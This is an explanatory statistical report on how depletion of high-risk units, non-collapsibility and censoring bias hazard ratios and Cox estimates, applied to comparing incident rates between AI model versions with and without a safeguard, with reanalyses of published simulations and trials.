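The hazard ratio peaks at about 0.82 shortly after month 13 and then falls, because by then the old version has few high-risk accounts left, while the new version is still losing its own. Once almost all of them have left both versions, the ratio returns to 0.005/0.01 = 0.5, the ratio for low-risk accounts. The safeguard halves every hazard, so each group of accounts drops out at half the rate on the new version, and its mix of accounts after 12 months matches the old version's after 6.

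*The built-in selection bias of hazard ratios formalized using structural causal models* (Post, van den Heuvel and Putter, 2024) splits the observed hazard ratio into two factors. If a treatment multiplies everyone's hazard by the same amount, the ratio in a randomised trial equals that amount times the ratio of the treated to the untreated survivors' average frailty, meaning their underlying level of risk. In month 12 of the constructed log, the accounts still at risk on the new version would have an average hazard of 0.0241 without the safeguard, against 0.0147 for those on the old version. The second factor is therefore 1.63, and multiplying it by the safeguard's effect of 0.5 gives an observed ratio of 0.82.

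The standardized difference in the high-risk share rises from zero on the first day to about 0.10 in month 3 and 0.23 in month 12, well past the usual threshold of 0.1. It rises even when the weights are correct, because they balance the accounts that started, while the hazard is a rate among the accounts that remain.

### Why the same effect in every group gives a different overall ratio

Statisticians call the hazard ratio non-collapsible, because its value for a whole population can differ from the value that every subgroup shares.

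Daniel, Zhang and Farewell (2020), in *Making apples from oranges*, explain the reason by turning hazards into risks. A hazard counts only those who have survived so far, so an analyst cannot average it over the starting mix, but a risk counts everybody who started. If an account has risk p by a given month on the old version, and the new version multiplies its hazard by θ at every moment, its risk on the new version is

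1 − (1 − p)^θ

With θ = 0.5, a high-risk account's 12-month risk falls from 90.9% to 69.9%, and a low-risk account's from 11.3% to 5.8%. The high-risk account's risk falls by less than a quarter and the low-risk account's by almost half, because a risk close to 100% changes proportionally less when the hazard changes. Over the whole mix, the risk is 27.2% on the old version and 18.6% on the new. If the hazard ratio for the whole population were also 0.5, the formula would give 14.7% for the new version. The two results differ because the formula is nonlinear, so applying it to each group and then averaging gives a different result from applying it to the average risk.

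Daniel and colleagues show that the marginal hazard ratio is always closer to 1 than the conditional one, unless the treatment has no effect or the characteristic is unrelated to the outcome. In their simulated randomised trial, the conditional ratio was 2.7 and the marginal ratio 1.9. They also reanalysed a real trial of 188 patients with a chronic liver disease. The hazard ratio was 0.47 with treatment as the only variable, 0.48 after treatment weighting on bilirubin (a blood measure of liver function), and 0.42 with bilirubin in the Cox model. The last two differ because weighting estimates a marginal ratio, while including bilirubin in the model estimates a conditional one. The trial is too small to prove this by itself (the confidence interval around 0.47 runs from 0.31 to 0.72), but the difference is in the direction the theory predicts.

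### A safeguard that seems to wear off

A team that had a year of data on both versions and fitted a separate hazard ratio for each quarter would get about 0.54 for the first quarter and 0.80 for the fourth. The team could easily mistake this rise for a sign that attackers have learned to get around the safeguard. *Vaccine Efficacy Estimands Implied by Common Estimators* (Fay, Follmann and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem in vaccine trials, where a vaccine can appear to lose its protection over time even when its effect on each person's hazard is constant.

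Times to first incident cannot show which explanation is right. If all 1,000 accounts were identical and their hazards followed the columns of the table above, the log would contain the same two survival curves, but the safeguard really would be weakening. Post and colleagues note that different combinations of frailty and changing effects can produce the same data. They add that clustered data, such as family records, could in theory separate shared frailty from a changing effect. In a deployment log, the nearest equivalent would be several deployments run by one customer.

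Grouping accounts by their recorded characteristics helps more. In the constructed log, a team that knew each account's risk level would find a hazard ratio of 0.5 in both risk groups in every quarter. Real logs record only some of what makes an account risky, so some depletion of high-risk accounts remains within any group an analyst can define.

Statisticians disagree about whether a hazard ratio that changes with the length of follow-up measures a causal effect. Post and colleagues hold that using it as one requires untestable assumptions, because the survivors being compared are different kinds of people. Bartlett and colleagues answer that it is still a causal quantity for a population. If every account started on the new version, the incident rate in month 12 among accounts still without an incident would be 0.82 times the rate if every account had started on the old one. That comparison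 is correct, and the difference between the survivors is part of the version's effect.

However, a developer deciding whether to remove the safeguard after a year needs the conditional ratio, because removal would double the hazard of every account still running. From the population ratio of 0.82, the developer might wrongly conclude that removal would raise the incident rate by only about a fifth.

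### What a Cox model estimates

Struthers and Kalbfleisch worked out in 1986 what the single ratio from a Cox model approaches, as the sample grows, when the true ratio changes over time. Meng, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient and Debiased Learning of Average Hazard Under Non-Proportional Hazards*, give an approximation. With subscript 0 for the old version and 1 for the new,

ln θ ≈ ∫ w(t) h₀(t) ln[h₁(t)/h₀(t)] dt / ∫ w(t) h₀(t) dt

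w(t) = p₀ p₁ π₀(t) π₁(t) / [p₀ π₀(t) + p₁ π₁(t)]

Here p₀ and p₁ are the versions' shares of all accounts, which are one half each after treatment weighting. π₀(t) is the probability that an account on the old version has had no incident by time t and is still covered by the log, and so remains in the risk set. π₁(t) is the same probability for the new version. The estimate is thus a weighted average of the log hazard ratio over time. Censoring affects it only through π₀ and π₁, which determine how much each month counts.

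The exact limit is slightly different. Fay and colleagues describe it, for data without censoring, as a ratio of weighted hazards whose weights depend on the ratio itself, so an analyst has to solve for it numerically. For the constructed log, with balanced versions and equal follow-up, the exact limits are:

| Follow-up on both versions | Marginal hazard ratio at the end | Ratio from the Cox model |
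|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 0.60 | 0.54 |
| 6 months | 0.70 | 0.58 |
| 12 months | 0.82 | 0.64 |
| 24 months | 0.70 | 0.68 |

The approximation gives 0.54 for 3 months of follow-up and 0.63 for 12. The Cox ratio changes more slowly than the marginal ratio because early months have more weight. In the approximate formula, a moment in month 12 has about a quarter of the weight of a moment on the first day, mainly because the old version's hazard has fallen so far by then.

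In the constructed log, the old version has 12 months of follow-up and the new version only 3. After month 3 no account on the new version is at risk, so π₁(t) is zero, which makes w(t) zero. The Cox ratio is 0.54, the same as if the old version's records had also stopped at month 3. About 108 accounts on the old version have a first incident within the year. The 69 first incidents that happen after month 3 don't affect the ratio, just as account C's incident didn't in the six-row log.

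The team can therefore trust 0.54 as an answer about the first three months, but not as a fixed property of the safeguard. If the team repeats the analysis nine months later, when the new version also has a full year of follow-up, the ratio will be 0.64, even though neither the safeguard nor the customers have changed. Two developers with equally good safeguards would also publish different ratios if one followed its accounts for longer. Meng and colleagues raise this problem for medical studies that differ only in how they recruit and follow patients.

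The Cox ratio also depends on how many accounts are followed into the later months, not just on the longest follow-up in the log. Suppose accounts on both versions had started at an even rate over the 12 months before the cut-off date, instead of all on one day. Some accounts would still have almost a year of follow-up, but only half would have started early enough for the log to cover their sixth month. The later months would therefore have less weight, and the Cox ratio would be 0.60 instead of 0.64. This censoring is non-informative because an account's start date is unrelated to its risk, so the Kaplan–Meier curves would remain correct on average. However, non-informative censoring leaves the Cox ratio unchanged on average only when the hazards are proportional.

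Whether 0.54 is biased depends on what it is meant to estimate. Gruber and colleagues defined the true marginal ratio as the one that two years of follow-up without censoring would give. By that definition, early censoring biases the estimate towards the conditional ratio. When they tested a scenario with heavy early censoring unrelated to treatment or risk, the marginal estimates moved away from 1 and towards the conditional value of 2.0. Daniel and colleagues instead treat the length of the study and its censoring as part of what the marginal ratio means. The first definition suits a team that wants to know about a full year of use, for which 0.54 overstates the benefit. Under the second, 0.54 and 0.64 are both correct for the follow-up that produced them, and a team that reports either should state that follow-up. How far the estimate moves depends on the amount of censoring and on how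 common incidents are. *Estimation of Marginal Hazard Ratios* (Barros and Häggström, 2024) varied the amount of censoring systematically, and *Revisiting the hazards of hazard ratios through simulations and case studies* (Abrahamowicz, Beauchamp and colleagues, 2025) used both simulated and real data to examine the effect of how common incidents are.

Daniel and colleagues describe a way to make hazard ratios from different logs comparable. The analyst first fits a Cox model that includes the account characteristics, uses it to predict every account's survival curve on each version, and averages the curves by version. The analyst then simulates a large number of first-incident times from the two average curves and cuts the simulated records off at the length of follow-up the comparison requires. Fitting a Cox model with version as its only variable to these records gives the marginal hazard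 ratio for that follow-up.

A developer that reported a hazard ratio of 0.64 for an earlier safeguard after a year could use this procedure to recompute the ratio for three months and compare it fairly with 0.54 for the latest one. The procedure can shorten the follow-up but not extend it, because the log has no data on the new version's later months. It also requires the first Cox model to be correct.

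### Updating the propensity score during follow-up

Much of the work on depletion in propensity-score studies comes from Sentinel, the US drug-safety system. In a simulation for Sentinel, Gruber and colleagues isolated depletion from confounding by giving every treated person an untreated counterpart with the same characteristics. The drug doubled everyone's hazard. By the end of month 24, a quarter of the group had had an event. In that month, 1.60% of the treated and 1.08% of the untreated had one, a ratio of about 1.5. The treated survivors were by then less risky than the untreated survivors on every characteristic.

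As Gruber and colleagues suggest, weighting the late months more heavily would correct the effect of early censoring on the marginal ratio, but only if both versions have accounts in those months. The constructed log has no accounts on the new version after month 3, so weighting cannot correct the ratio in this case.

The direct way to estimate the conditional ratio is to put every characteristic into the Cox model, but this becomes difficult when there are dozens of characteristics and few incidents. Adding only the propensity score is simpler, but it gives an estimate somewhere between the marginal and the conditional ratio.

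Accounts with the same propensity score can have very different risks. Suppose 400 accounts all have a score of 0.5, with 200 high-risk and 200 low-risk, and half of each group is on each version. With the hazards of the constructed log, about 55 high-risk accounts are still at risk on the new version after six months and 30 on the old, compared with 97 and 94 low-risk accounts. All these accounts still have an original score of 0.5, although the two versions now have different mixes of high-risk and low-risk accounts. A new score, estimated only from the accounts still at risk, would be 0.65 for the high-risk accounts and 0.51 for the low-risk ones.

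Wyss (2018), in *Using Time-Dependent Propensity Scores to Correct for Differential Depletion of Susceptibles*, turns this into a method. At several points during follow-up, the analyst re-estimates the propensity score among the people still at risk, using their characteristics as measured at the start, and includes the updated score in the Cox model as a variable that changes over time. *Use of Time-Dependent Propensity Scores to Adjust Hazard Ratio Estimates* also presents this approach as a remedy for groups that become unbalanced as high-risk members leave.

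Wyss tested the method on simulated outcomes for real patients. Each simulated dataset drew 40,000 people from a group of 79,265 who had started taking the blood thinner dabigatran or warfarin. The 20 scenarios combined a conditional hazard ratio of 2 or 3, an outcome in 2, 5, 10, 20 or 50% of people, and a moderate or weak correlation between the propensity score and the risk of the outcome. When outcomes were common, the methods that conditioned on the original score gave biased estimates of the conditional hazard ratio, while the updated score gave approximately unbiased estimates.

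In the simulated drug data, depletion was negligible when fewer than 10% of people had the outcome and the correlation was moderate, or when fewer than 5% had it and the correlation was weak. These thresholds give safety teams only a rough idea of when to worry about depletion. In the constructed log, about 11% of accounts on the old version would have an incident within three months, and 27% within a year. A product with one incident per thousand accounts would be far below both thresholds.

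The method has limits that matter for model versions. When a treatment helps some people more than others, no single conditional ratio exists, and Wyss did not simulate this case. The simulations also left out confounding that develops during follow-up and censoring related to risk, such as customers leaving after a near miss. After month 3 of the constructed log, every account still at risk is on the old version, so the score can no longer be estimated.

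Comparing accounts only within matched pairs also limits depletion. Once one member of a pair has an incident or leaves, the analysis drops the other too, so the two sides have less opportunity to become unbalanced. In the main scenario of Gruber and colleagues, this analysis came closest to the conditional hazard ratio among the methods that conditioned on the propensity score, but its standard error was about twice that of a Cox model that included all the characteristics.

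The choice between the two analyses of matched data can change a published hazard ratio. *On hazard ratio estimators by proportional hazards models in matched-pair cohort studies* uses 446 pairs of breast cancer patients, in which one woman had chemotherapy and the other did not. The treated woman was the first to relapse or die in 198 pairs, and the untreated woman was first in 135, so the within-pair hazard ratio is 198/135 = 1.47. A Cox model that ignored the pairing gave 1.33 for the same women.

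### Accounts that migrated from the old version

Depletion also causes a problem when customers move between versions. In the constructed log, the new version comes out when the old version's accounts are nine months old. Of the accounts that have had no incident by then, only 4.3% are high-risk, compared with 20% of all accounts at the start. Customers that move on release day without having had an incident come from this lower-risk group.

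Suppose the team enters these customers as new accounts on the new version and starts the clock on the day they moved. In the next three months, 2.5% of them have a first incident. On the old version, the risk in the first three months, with the full mix of accounts, is 11.4%. The safeguard would seem to prevent 78% of incidents, but the correct figure for three months is 44%. Even a safeguard with no effect would seem to prevent 58%, because the accounts that moved would have a three-month risk of 4.8% on either version.

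Treatment weights correct this only partly. If the log records the risk level, the analyst can weight the few high-risk accounts that moved so that they make up 20% again. But nine months without an incident is also evidence of low risk, and weights based on characteristics recorded at the start don't capture it. It would be worse to keep the original start date and assign the account's whole history to the new version, because that credits the new version with nine incident-free months that the account spent on the old one.

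A team can still learn from these accounts in a separate analysis, by comparing them from month nine onwards with accounts of the same age that stayed on the old version. If moving is unrelated to risk, both groups start with 4.3% high-risk accounts. The hazard is 0.0091 per month for the accounts that moved and 0.0182 for those that stayed, a ratio of 0.5. Accounts on the new version from their first day would show a ratio of 0.78 at the same age, because more of their high-risk members would remain.

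In a longer log, this comparison can help distinguish depletion from a weakened safeguard. Moving late will still halve an account's hazard if the only change is depletion, but will reduce it by less if attackers have learned to get around the safeguard. The analyst needs a new propensity score for the decision to move, estimated from the log up to month nine, including any warnings or near misses. Customers who move because of a near miss that the log does not record would make the safeguard look weaker than it is.

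## A simulation of 270 scenarios: how far censoring moves weighted and matched estimates

In the constructed log, the same safeguard gives a Cox ratio of 0.54 after three months and 0.64 after a year. These figures come from one invented population with two levels of risk, so they can't show how large such shifts are when many characteristics affect risk and the analyst must estimate the propensity score. Barros and Häggström studied this by simulation, varying the share of censored records from 10 to 90% and comparing treatment weights with full matching. The earlier simulations that included censoring covered only a few amounts of it.

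### The simulated subjects

Each subject has ten characteristics. Six are yes-or-no characteristics with even odds, and four follow a standard normal distribution. As in Austin's simulations, four of the ten affect both the choice of treatment and the outcome. The time to the event follows a Weibull distribution. With u for a random number between 0 and 1, and Z = 1 for a treated subject and 0 for an untreated one, it is

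Y = [−ln(u) / (λ × exp(α\*Z + β₁X₁ + … + β₁₀X₁₀))]^(1/2)

Here λ is 0.00002 and exp(α\*) is the conditional hazard ratio. The exponent of 1/2 makes every subject's hazard rise in proportion to time, whereas the hazards in the constructed log are constant. Risk also varies less between subjects than between accounts in the constructed log. A subject one standard deviation above the average on the log scale has about twice the average hazard, while a high-risk account has twenty times the hazard of a low-risk one.

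Barros and Häggström, like Austin, adjusted the conditional ratio until the marginal ratio reached their target of 0.5, 0.8, 1, 1.25 or 2.

Every subject also has a censoring time unrelated to treatment, characteristics or time to the event, and the simulated record ends at the event or the censoring time, whichever comes first. In half the scenarios, censoring times are spread evenly between zero and an upper limit. A deployment log would look like this if customers had joined both versions at a steady rate since a common release date. In the other half, censoring times follow a Weibull distribution. Adjusting the upper limit or the Weibull scale produces the intended share of censored records.

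The simulation combined nine censoring rates, five marginal ratios, three sample sizes (2,000, 6,000 and 10,000) and two censoring distributions into 270 scenarios, with 1,000 datasets per scenario. In each dataset, a logistic regression on all ten characteristics estimated the propensity scores. A Cox model with treatment as its only variable then estimated the marginal ratio, using either treatment weights or full-matching weights.

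The simulation also included an ideal-trial version, in which every subject appears twice, once treated and once untreated, with a separate event time for each. The two groups are therefore identical at the start, which randomisation cannot guarantee. Everyone has the same propensity score, so weighting and matching both reduce to an ordinary Cox model. Any systematic error in this version must come from what happens after the start.

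### What "bias" means in this study

Bias here is the distance between the average estimate and the true marginal ratio, which is the ratio we would get by following every subject until they had the event. Relative bias is this distance divided by the true ratio. *On hazard ratio estimators by proportional hazards models in matched-pair cohort studies* uses the same standard and calculates the true marginal ratio from a simulated dataset of size 5,000,000 with no censoring.

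In Gruber and colleagues' main scenario, the treatment-weighted estimate was off by about 2% when judged by their two-year standard, although only 5% of patients had an observed outcome. The error would be larger if judged by complete follow-up, because the marginal ratio would have moved closer to 1 by the time every patient had an outcome.

Complete follow-up is an unrealistic standard for a deployment log. On the new version of the constructed log, a low-risk account has its first incident after 200 months on average (nearly 17 years), and no developer keeps a model version in service that long. If one did, and followed all accounts on both versions to their first incident, the Cox ratio would be 0.57. Barros and Häggström define bias relative to complete follow-up, so by their definition the 0.54 from three months of data is biased by only −4%. A team interested in the first year would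 instead compare 0.54 with the first-year ratio of 0.64 and find an error of about −15%.

### How far the estimates move

The following results are for the ideal-trial version with 6,000 units, a true marginal ratio of 0.5 and evenly spread censoring times.

| Records censored | Average estimate | Relative bias | Share of 95% intervals containing the true ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.49 | −3% | 0.98 |
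| 50% | 0.47 | −6% | 0.65 |
| 70% | 0.44 | −11% | 0.27 |
| 80% | 0.43 | −14% | 0.25 |
| 90% | 0.41 | −17% | 0.43 |

The estimates move away from 1, towards the conditional ratio, because censoring removes late events more often than early ones. With 80% of records censored, a treatment that halves the marginal hazard appears to cut it by 57%. With a true ratio of 2, the relative bias was +7% at 50% censoring, +17% at 80% and +22% at 90%. This is the same error with the groups swapped. At 80% censoring, for example, the two estimated ratios are about 0.43 and 2.3, which are reciprocals. Weibull censoring times gave similar results.

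When the true ratio was 1, the estimates were unbiased at every censoring rate. If a treatment has no effect, both groups lose their high-risk members at the same speed, so cutting the follow-up short does not shift the estimate. Barros and Häggström conclude that this kind of censoring is unlikely to make an ineffective treatment look effective. A safety team can therefore rely more on a test of whether two versions differ than on the estimated size of the difference.

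With larger samples, the confidence intervals contained the true ratio of 0.5 less often. At 80% censoring, 77% of intervals contained it with 2,000 units, 25% with 6,000 and 4% with 10,000. The estimates centred on 0.43 at every sample size, so more data only narrowed the intervals around that value. At 90% censoring the estimates were further off, but so few events remained that the intervals were wider and contained 0.5 more often.

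A developer that assigned customers to model versions at random would remove the confounding but still have this error. In the simulations where subjects' characteristics influenced the choice of treatment, the relative bias with 6,000 subjects was again −14% at 80% censoring, both for treatment weights and for full matching.

In one illustration with 50,000 units and 80% censoring, a Cox model that included all ten characteristics still gave the correct conditional ratio, but the model with treatment alone got the marginal ratio wrong. Barros and Häggström urge researchers to report the conditional ratio and survival curves alongside the marginal ratio.

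The table should not be used to correct estimates from a real log. About 85% of the constructed log's records are censored, so going by the table, the bias would be roughly −15%, but the actual difference from complete follow-up is −4%. The bias can also be in the opposite direction. If follow-up on both versions stopped after 12 months, the ratio would be 0.64, which is 13% above the 0.57 from complete follow-up. If it stopped after 24 months, the ratio would be 20% above. Over a longer period, the ratio of 0.5 among low-risk accounts brings the average back down.

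*Bias and Sensitivity Analysis When Estimating Treatment Effects from the Cox Model* describes a similar reversal. Its simulation uses a Cox model that omits a characteristic balanced between the groups, and measures bias as the distance from the conditional ratio. The bias grew as censoring rose to about half of the records, then shrank as censoring rose further. How far censoring moves an estimate therefore depends on both how many records end early and how risk is spread across accounts.

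### Event-probability weights

Wyss and colleagues had suggested giving more weight to the late part of follow-up, but Barros and Häggström knew of no concrete proposal for constructing such weights. They tried a correction of their own. It multiplies each subject's treatment weight or matching weight by the probability that the subject has an observed event:

w = (treatment or matching weight) × P(observed event, given treatment and characteristics)

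The weight stays fixed throughout follow-up, unlike the more common censoring weights, which change over time. In practice the probability is unknown, so the analyst estimates it with a logistic regression of the event indicator on treatment and all the characteristics.

For the ideal-trial version in the table above, the weights removed nearly all of the bias at moderate censoring. At 50% censoring, the relative bias was +2% and the intervals contained the true ratio 99% of the time. At 80% censoring, the bias was −7%, half of what it was without the weights, and coverage was 88%. At 90% censoring, the bias was still −12% and coverage was 79%. These figures use the true event probabilities, which are known only in a simulation. Estimated probabilities did about as well, with the same bias at 80% and 90% censoring and coverage of 87% and 82%. Barros and Häggström consider heavy censoring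 an unsolved problem.

The constructed log helps explain why the weights work. Suppose both versions had 12 months of follow-up. If we multiply each version's 200 high-risk and 800 low-risk accounts by their 12-month risks (90.9% and 11.3% on the old version, 69.9% and 5.8% on the new), high-risk accounts make up 67% of the weighted total on the old version and 75% on the new.

The shares differ because a chance already close to 100% can't rise much further, which limits the weight of high-risk accounts on the old version. The new version now starts with the riskier mix, which raises the ratio of the starting hazards from 0.50 to 0.56. Depletion creates the same kind of imbalance over time, so the weights add part of the missing later months' effect at the start.

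When follow-up is short, all the chances are well below 100% and this difference nearly disappears. With 3 months on both versions, high-risk accounts make up 79% of the weighted total on the old version and 81% on the new one. This fits the simulation, where the weights performed poorly under heavy censoring.

The correction can also move an estimate in the wrong direction. With 12 months of follow-up on both versions, treatment weights alone give a Cox ratio of 0.64, compared with 0.57 from complete follow-up. Adding event-probability weights raises it to 0.71. The correction helped in the simulation because censoring there had moved the estimates away from 1, and the correction moved them back towards it.

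### When the new version has been in use for less time

The simulation gave both groups the same distribution of censoring times. The distributions are rarely the same in deployment logs, because a new version's accounts have had less time in use. The calculation below is this report's own. It applies event-probability weights to the constructed log, with 3 months of follow-up on the new version and 12 on the old.

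If the safeguard does nothing, high-risk accounts have a hazard of 0.20 per month on both versions and low-risk accounts have a hazard of 0.01, so the correct hazard ratio is 1. The chance of an observed incident is 1 − exp(−hazard × months of follow-up). For a high-risk account on the new version, with 3 months of follow-up, it is 1 − exp(−0.20 × 3) = 45.1%.

| Accounts | Number after treatment weighting | Chance of an observed incident | Number after event-probability weighting |
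|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk, new version | 200 | 45.1% | 90.2 |
| Low-risk, new version | 800 | 2.96% | 23.6 |
| High-risk, old version | 200 | 90.9% | 181.9 |
| Low-risk, old version | 800 | 11.3% | 90.5 |

High-risk accounts now make up 90.2/113.9 = 79% of the weighted total on the new version and 181.9/272.3 = 67% on the old. Treatment weighting had made the two mixes equal, and the correction has undone that. The average hazards on the first day are

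new version: 0.792 × 0.20 + 0.208 × 0.01 = 0.161

old version: 0.668 × 0.20 + 0.332 × 0.01 = 0.137

Their ratio is 1.17, although the two versions are equally safe. The ratio rises during the three months because the old version has a larger share of low-risk accounts and so loses a larger part of its remaining risk. The Cox model estimates it at 1.21. In a log of 1,000 accounts, random variation would hide an error of this size, but with tens of thousands of accounts the new version would seem clearly more dangerous.

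The next table compares this case with others. The last two columns give the Cox ratio that a very large log with the same mix of accounts would produce.

| Months of follow-up (new, old) | Safeguard | High-risk share, new version | High-risk share, old version | Ratio, treatment weights only | Ratio, event-probability weights added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 12 | halves every hazard | 75% | 67% | 0.64 | 0.71 |
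| 3, 3 | halves every hazard | 81% | 79% | 0.54 | 0.53 |
| 3, 12 | halves every hazard | 81% | 67% | 0.54 | 0.64 |
| 3, 12 | no effect | 79% | 67% | 1.00 | 1.21 |

In the third row, where the safeguard halves every hazard, the weights raise the estimate from 0.54 to 0.64, which happens to equal the ratio after a full year on both versions. This shift comes largely from the unequal follow-up, and it would occur with any new version that had been in use for less time. The weights raise the ratio even when the safeguard has no effect and there is nothing to recover. A team that tested them on the third row alone could therefore wrongly conclude that the weights had recovered the missing nine months.

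This happens because an account's event probability depends on how long the log covers it as well as on how risky it is. In a logistic regression that includes the version, the estimated version effect will include the effect of the old version's extra nine months in the log. If the analyst leaves the version out of that regression, accounts with the same risk get the same extra weight on both versions, and the false effect disappears. But the correction worked in the simulation because the weights differed between versions.

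Cutting the old version's records at month 3 also removes the false effect, because high-risk accounts then make up 79% of the weighted total on both versions if the safeguard does nothing. But when the safeguard does work, the weights barely change the estimate after this cut (second row of the table). For a new version with only a few months of use, the weights either barely change the estimate or introduce a new bias.

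Treatment weights alone give the correct ratio of 1.00 in the no-effect case because the cut-off date ends records regardless of risk. But in some of the scenarios simulated in *On hazard ratio estimators by proportional hazards models in matched-pair cohort studies*, the censoring rate depended on both the treatment and the risk of the matched pair, which biased the marginal estimate even when the treatment had no effect. This could happen in a deployment log if high-risk customers left the old version more readily than the new one.

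The comparison within matched pairs did not have this problem in the same study. A pair counts towards the ratio only if the member with the shorter record had the event, so a pair contributes nothing if the new version's account reaches the cut-off date before either account has an incident. If each pair in the constructed log contained two accounts with the same risk, this method would give 0.5 on average, however unequal the follow-up. But 0.5 is the conditional ratio, and pairs matched only on the propensity score may contain accounts with very different risks.

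## When incidents are rare: a reanalysis that finds the problem small

In the constructed log, depletion moves the hazard ratio from 0.50 to 0.82 within a year, because most high-risk accounts on the old version have an incident in that time. If incidents are rare, nearly all high-risk accounts on both versions stay at risk, so the mix of high- and low-risk accounts hardly changes on either. Statisticians have argued about how much depletion matters in real data since the epidemiologist Miguel Hernán published the commentary *The Hazards of Hazard Ratios* in 2010, and much of the argument concerns one trial.

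### Hernán's argument and the hormone trial

The trial belonged to the Women's Health Initiative, a large US research programme, and randomly assigned 16,608 postmenopausal women to a combined hormone therapy or a placebo. Prentice and Aragaki (2022), in *Intention-to-Treat Comparisons in Randomized Trials*, list its hazard ratios for coronary heart disease by year:

| Year since assignment | Hazard ratio | 95% confidence interval |
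|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.81 | 1.09 to 3.01 |
| 2 | 1.34 | 0.82 to 2.18 |
| 3 | 1.27 | 0.64 to 2.50 |
| 4 | 1.25 | 0.74 to 2.12 |
| 5 | 1.45 | 0.81 to 2.59 |
| 6 and later | 0.70 | 0.42 to 1.14 |

The Cox ratio for the whole trial was 1.24. Taken at face value, the ratios for separate periods mean that the therapy harms women at first and protects them after the fifth year. Hernán argued that depletion could produce the same ratios even if the therapy is harmful throughout, because the therapy would bring on heart disease early in the most susceptible women. He did not calculate how large the differences in susceptibility would have to be to produce them.

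Prentice and Aragaki defend the yearly ratios as effects of random assignment, even though the women compared in year six are no longer two randomly assigned groups.

### How strong the hidden risk factor has to be

Abrahamowicz and colleagues measured the size of this bias because many of the more than 800 publications that cited Hernán gave it as a reason for avoiding hazard ratios. They simulated randomised trials, mostly with 4,000 people followed for ten years. In most scenarios the treatment doubled everybody's hazard. An unrecorded risk factor, equally common in both groups at the start, multiplied the hazard of people who had it. The Cox model adjusted for age and sex but not for this factor.

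Each scenario had 1,000 simulated datasets. Relative bias is measured on the log scale, against the hazard ratio set for each individual in the simulation. In the scenarios below, half of the people have the risk factor. The last column shows the bias converted back into a hazard ratio.

| Risk factor multiplies the hazard by | People with an event | Relative bias, log scale | Estimated ratio (true value 2) |
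|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 34% | −2% | 1.97 |
| 4 | 45% | −12% | 1.84 |
| 10 | 57% | −38% | 1.53 |
| 25 | 62% | −58% | 1.34 |

With the 25-fold factor, the yearly ratio fell to about 0.9 in year 4, so a harmful treatment looked protective for a while, as Hernán had warned. Abrahamowicz and colleagues consider such cases extreme, since epidemiological studies almost never report a factor of 15 or more. The bias was also smaller when events were rare. When fewer than 15% of people had an event, even a tenfold factor shifted the yearly estimates towards 1 by at most 18%, which would turn a ratio of 2 into 1.77.

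A formula that the statistician Irwin Bross devised for confounding shows why rarity helps. According to *Consequences of Depletion of Susceptibles for Hazard Ratio Estimators*, it also gives the ratio of the marginal to the conditional hazard ratio at a given moment when people are either susceptible or not. If high-risk accounts have k times the hazard of low-risk ones, and make up a share q₁ of the accounts at risk on the new version and q₀ on the old, then

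marginal ratio / conditional ratio = [1 + q₁(k − 1)] / [1 + q₀(k − 1)]

In month 12 of the constructed log, k is 20, q₁ is 7.4% and q₀ is 2.5%, which gives the same factor of 1.63 as before. If every hazard in the log is divided by 100, the high-risk accounts still have 20 times the hazard of the others, but after a year their share has only fallen from 20% to 19.8% on the new version and 19.6% on the old. The formula then gives a factor of 1.007, and the marginal ratio has moved from 0.500 to 0.504.

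### The hormone trial simulated again

Abrahamowicz and colleagues also simulated the hormone trial, with 16,600 women, a constant hazard ratio of 1.81 and follow-up that stopped after 335 events, the number in the real trial. In 6,000 simulated trials, a risk factor multiplied the hazard by 25. Only one of these trials had an overall hazard ratio as low as 1.24, and none had a ratio as low as 0.70 in the last period. In their most extreme scenario, which used a highly skewed continuous risk factor, 9.6% of trials had an overall ratio as low as 1.24 and 0.5% had a ratio as low as 0.70 in the last period.

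They think part of the decline has a simpler explanation, which is that many women stopped treatment. In the real trial, 42% of the women assigned to hormones stopped taking them. A simulation in which 6% stopped each year, with no hidden risk factor, produced a clearer decline than the simulations with a very strong one. Stopping can't explain the whole decline, because an analysis of the women who kept to their treatment gave 1.50, still well below 1.81. The therapy's effect may really have changed over time. A deployment log can contain the same pattern if customers on the new version switch the safeguard off after some months, since their accounts still count as new-version accounts. The developer can check this if the log records settings changes.

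By contrast, an earlier simulation by Stensrud and colleagues in 2017 reproduced much of the trial's decline with a constant average effect, but they assumed that 97% of the women had no risk of heart disease. Abrahamowicz and colleagues reran it with a 1% risk over seven years for untreated women in that group. The yearly ratio then fell from 1.78 to only about 1.35, rather than to 0.90. They consider zero risk implausible, partly because 4.4% of the women in the trial already had a history of heart disease or stroke.

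Still, a fall from 1.78 to 1.35 is large for a simulation in which fewer than 5% of women have an event. Part of the fall comes from also assuming that the therapy harmed some women far more than others. The rest happens because a small group has most of the events, so many women in that group drop out even though events are rare overall.

### Rare incidents concentrated in a few accounts

Although zero risk is implausible for heart disease, it is quite plausible for some accounts in a deployment. For example, if the incident is an agent deleting a customer's files, it can't happen on an account whose agent has no access to files.

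Suppose that 30 of 1,000 accounts give their agents such access and have the original high-risk hazards, 0.20 per month on the old version and 0.10 on the new, while the other 970 have a hazard of zero. Only 2.7% of all accounts would have an incident during a year on the old version, but the marginal hazard ratio would pass 1 in about month 7 and reach 1.65 in month 12. By then, nine of the 30 exposed accounts would still be at risk on the new version and fewer than three on the old. The Cox ratio for the year would be about 0.76, even though the safeguard halves the hazard for each of the 30 accounts.

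In this case, the team can restrict the comparison to the 30 accounts that could have the incident, among which the ratio is 0.5 in every month. This requires a record of permissions. A team should therefore check how common incidents are within the riskiest group it can identify before relying on their rarity.

Strobel, Wienke and Kuss (2023), in *How hazardous are hazard ratios?*, looked for bias from depletion in the individual patient data of 27 large randomised trials. They deleted a growing share of the early events, refitted the Cox model each time, and checked whether recorded risk factors left out of the model had become unbalanced. They found no evidence of the bias in any of the trials. Strobel (2025), in *Uncovering hidden influences*, attributes this mainly to small treatment effects and to entry criteria that make the patients similar.

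Neither reason necessarily holds for model versions, because a developer hopes a safeguard will have a large effect and nobody selects customers to be alike. If the chance of an incident is proportional to use, an account with 10,000 requests a day has 1,000 times the hazard of one with 10, well above the 25-fold factor in the simulations. But the log records volume of use, so an analyst can compare accounts that had similar volumes at the start. A safety team can also apply the method used on the 27 trials to its own log, if the log has enough incidents to delete.

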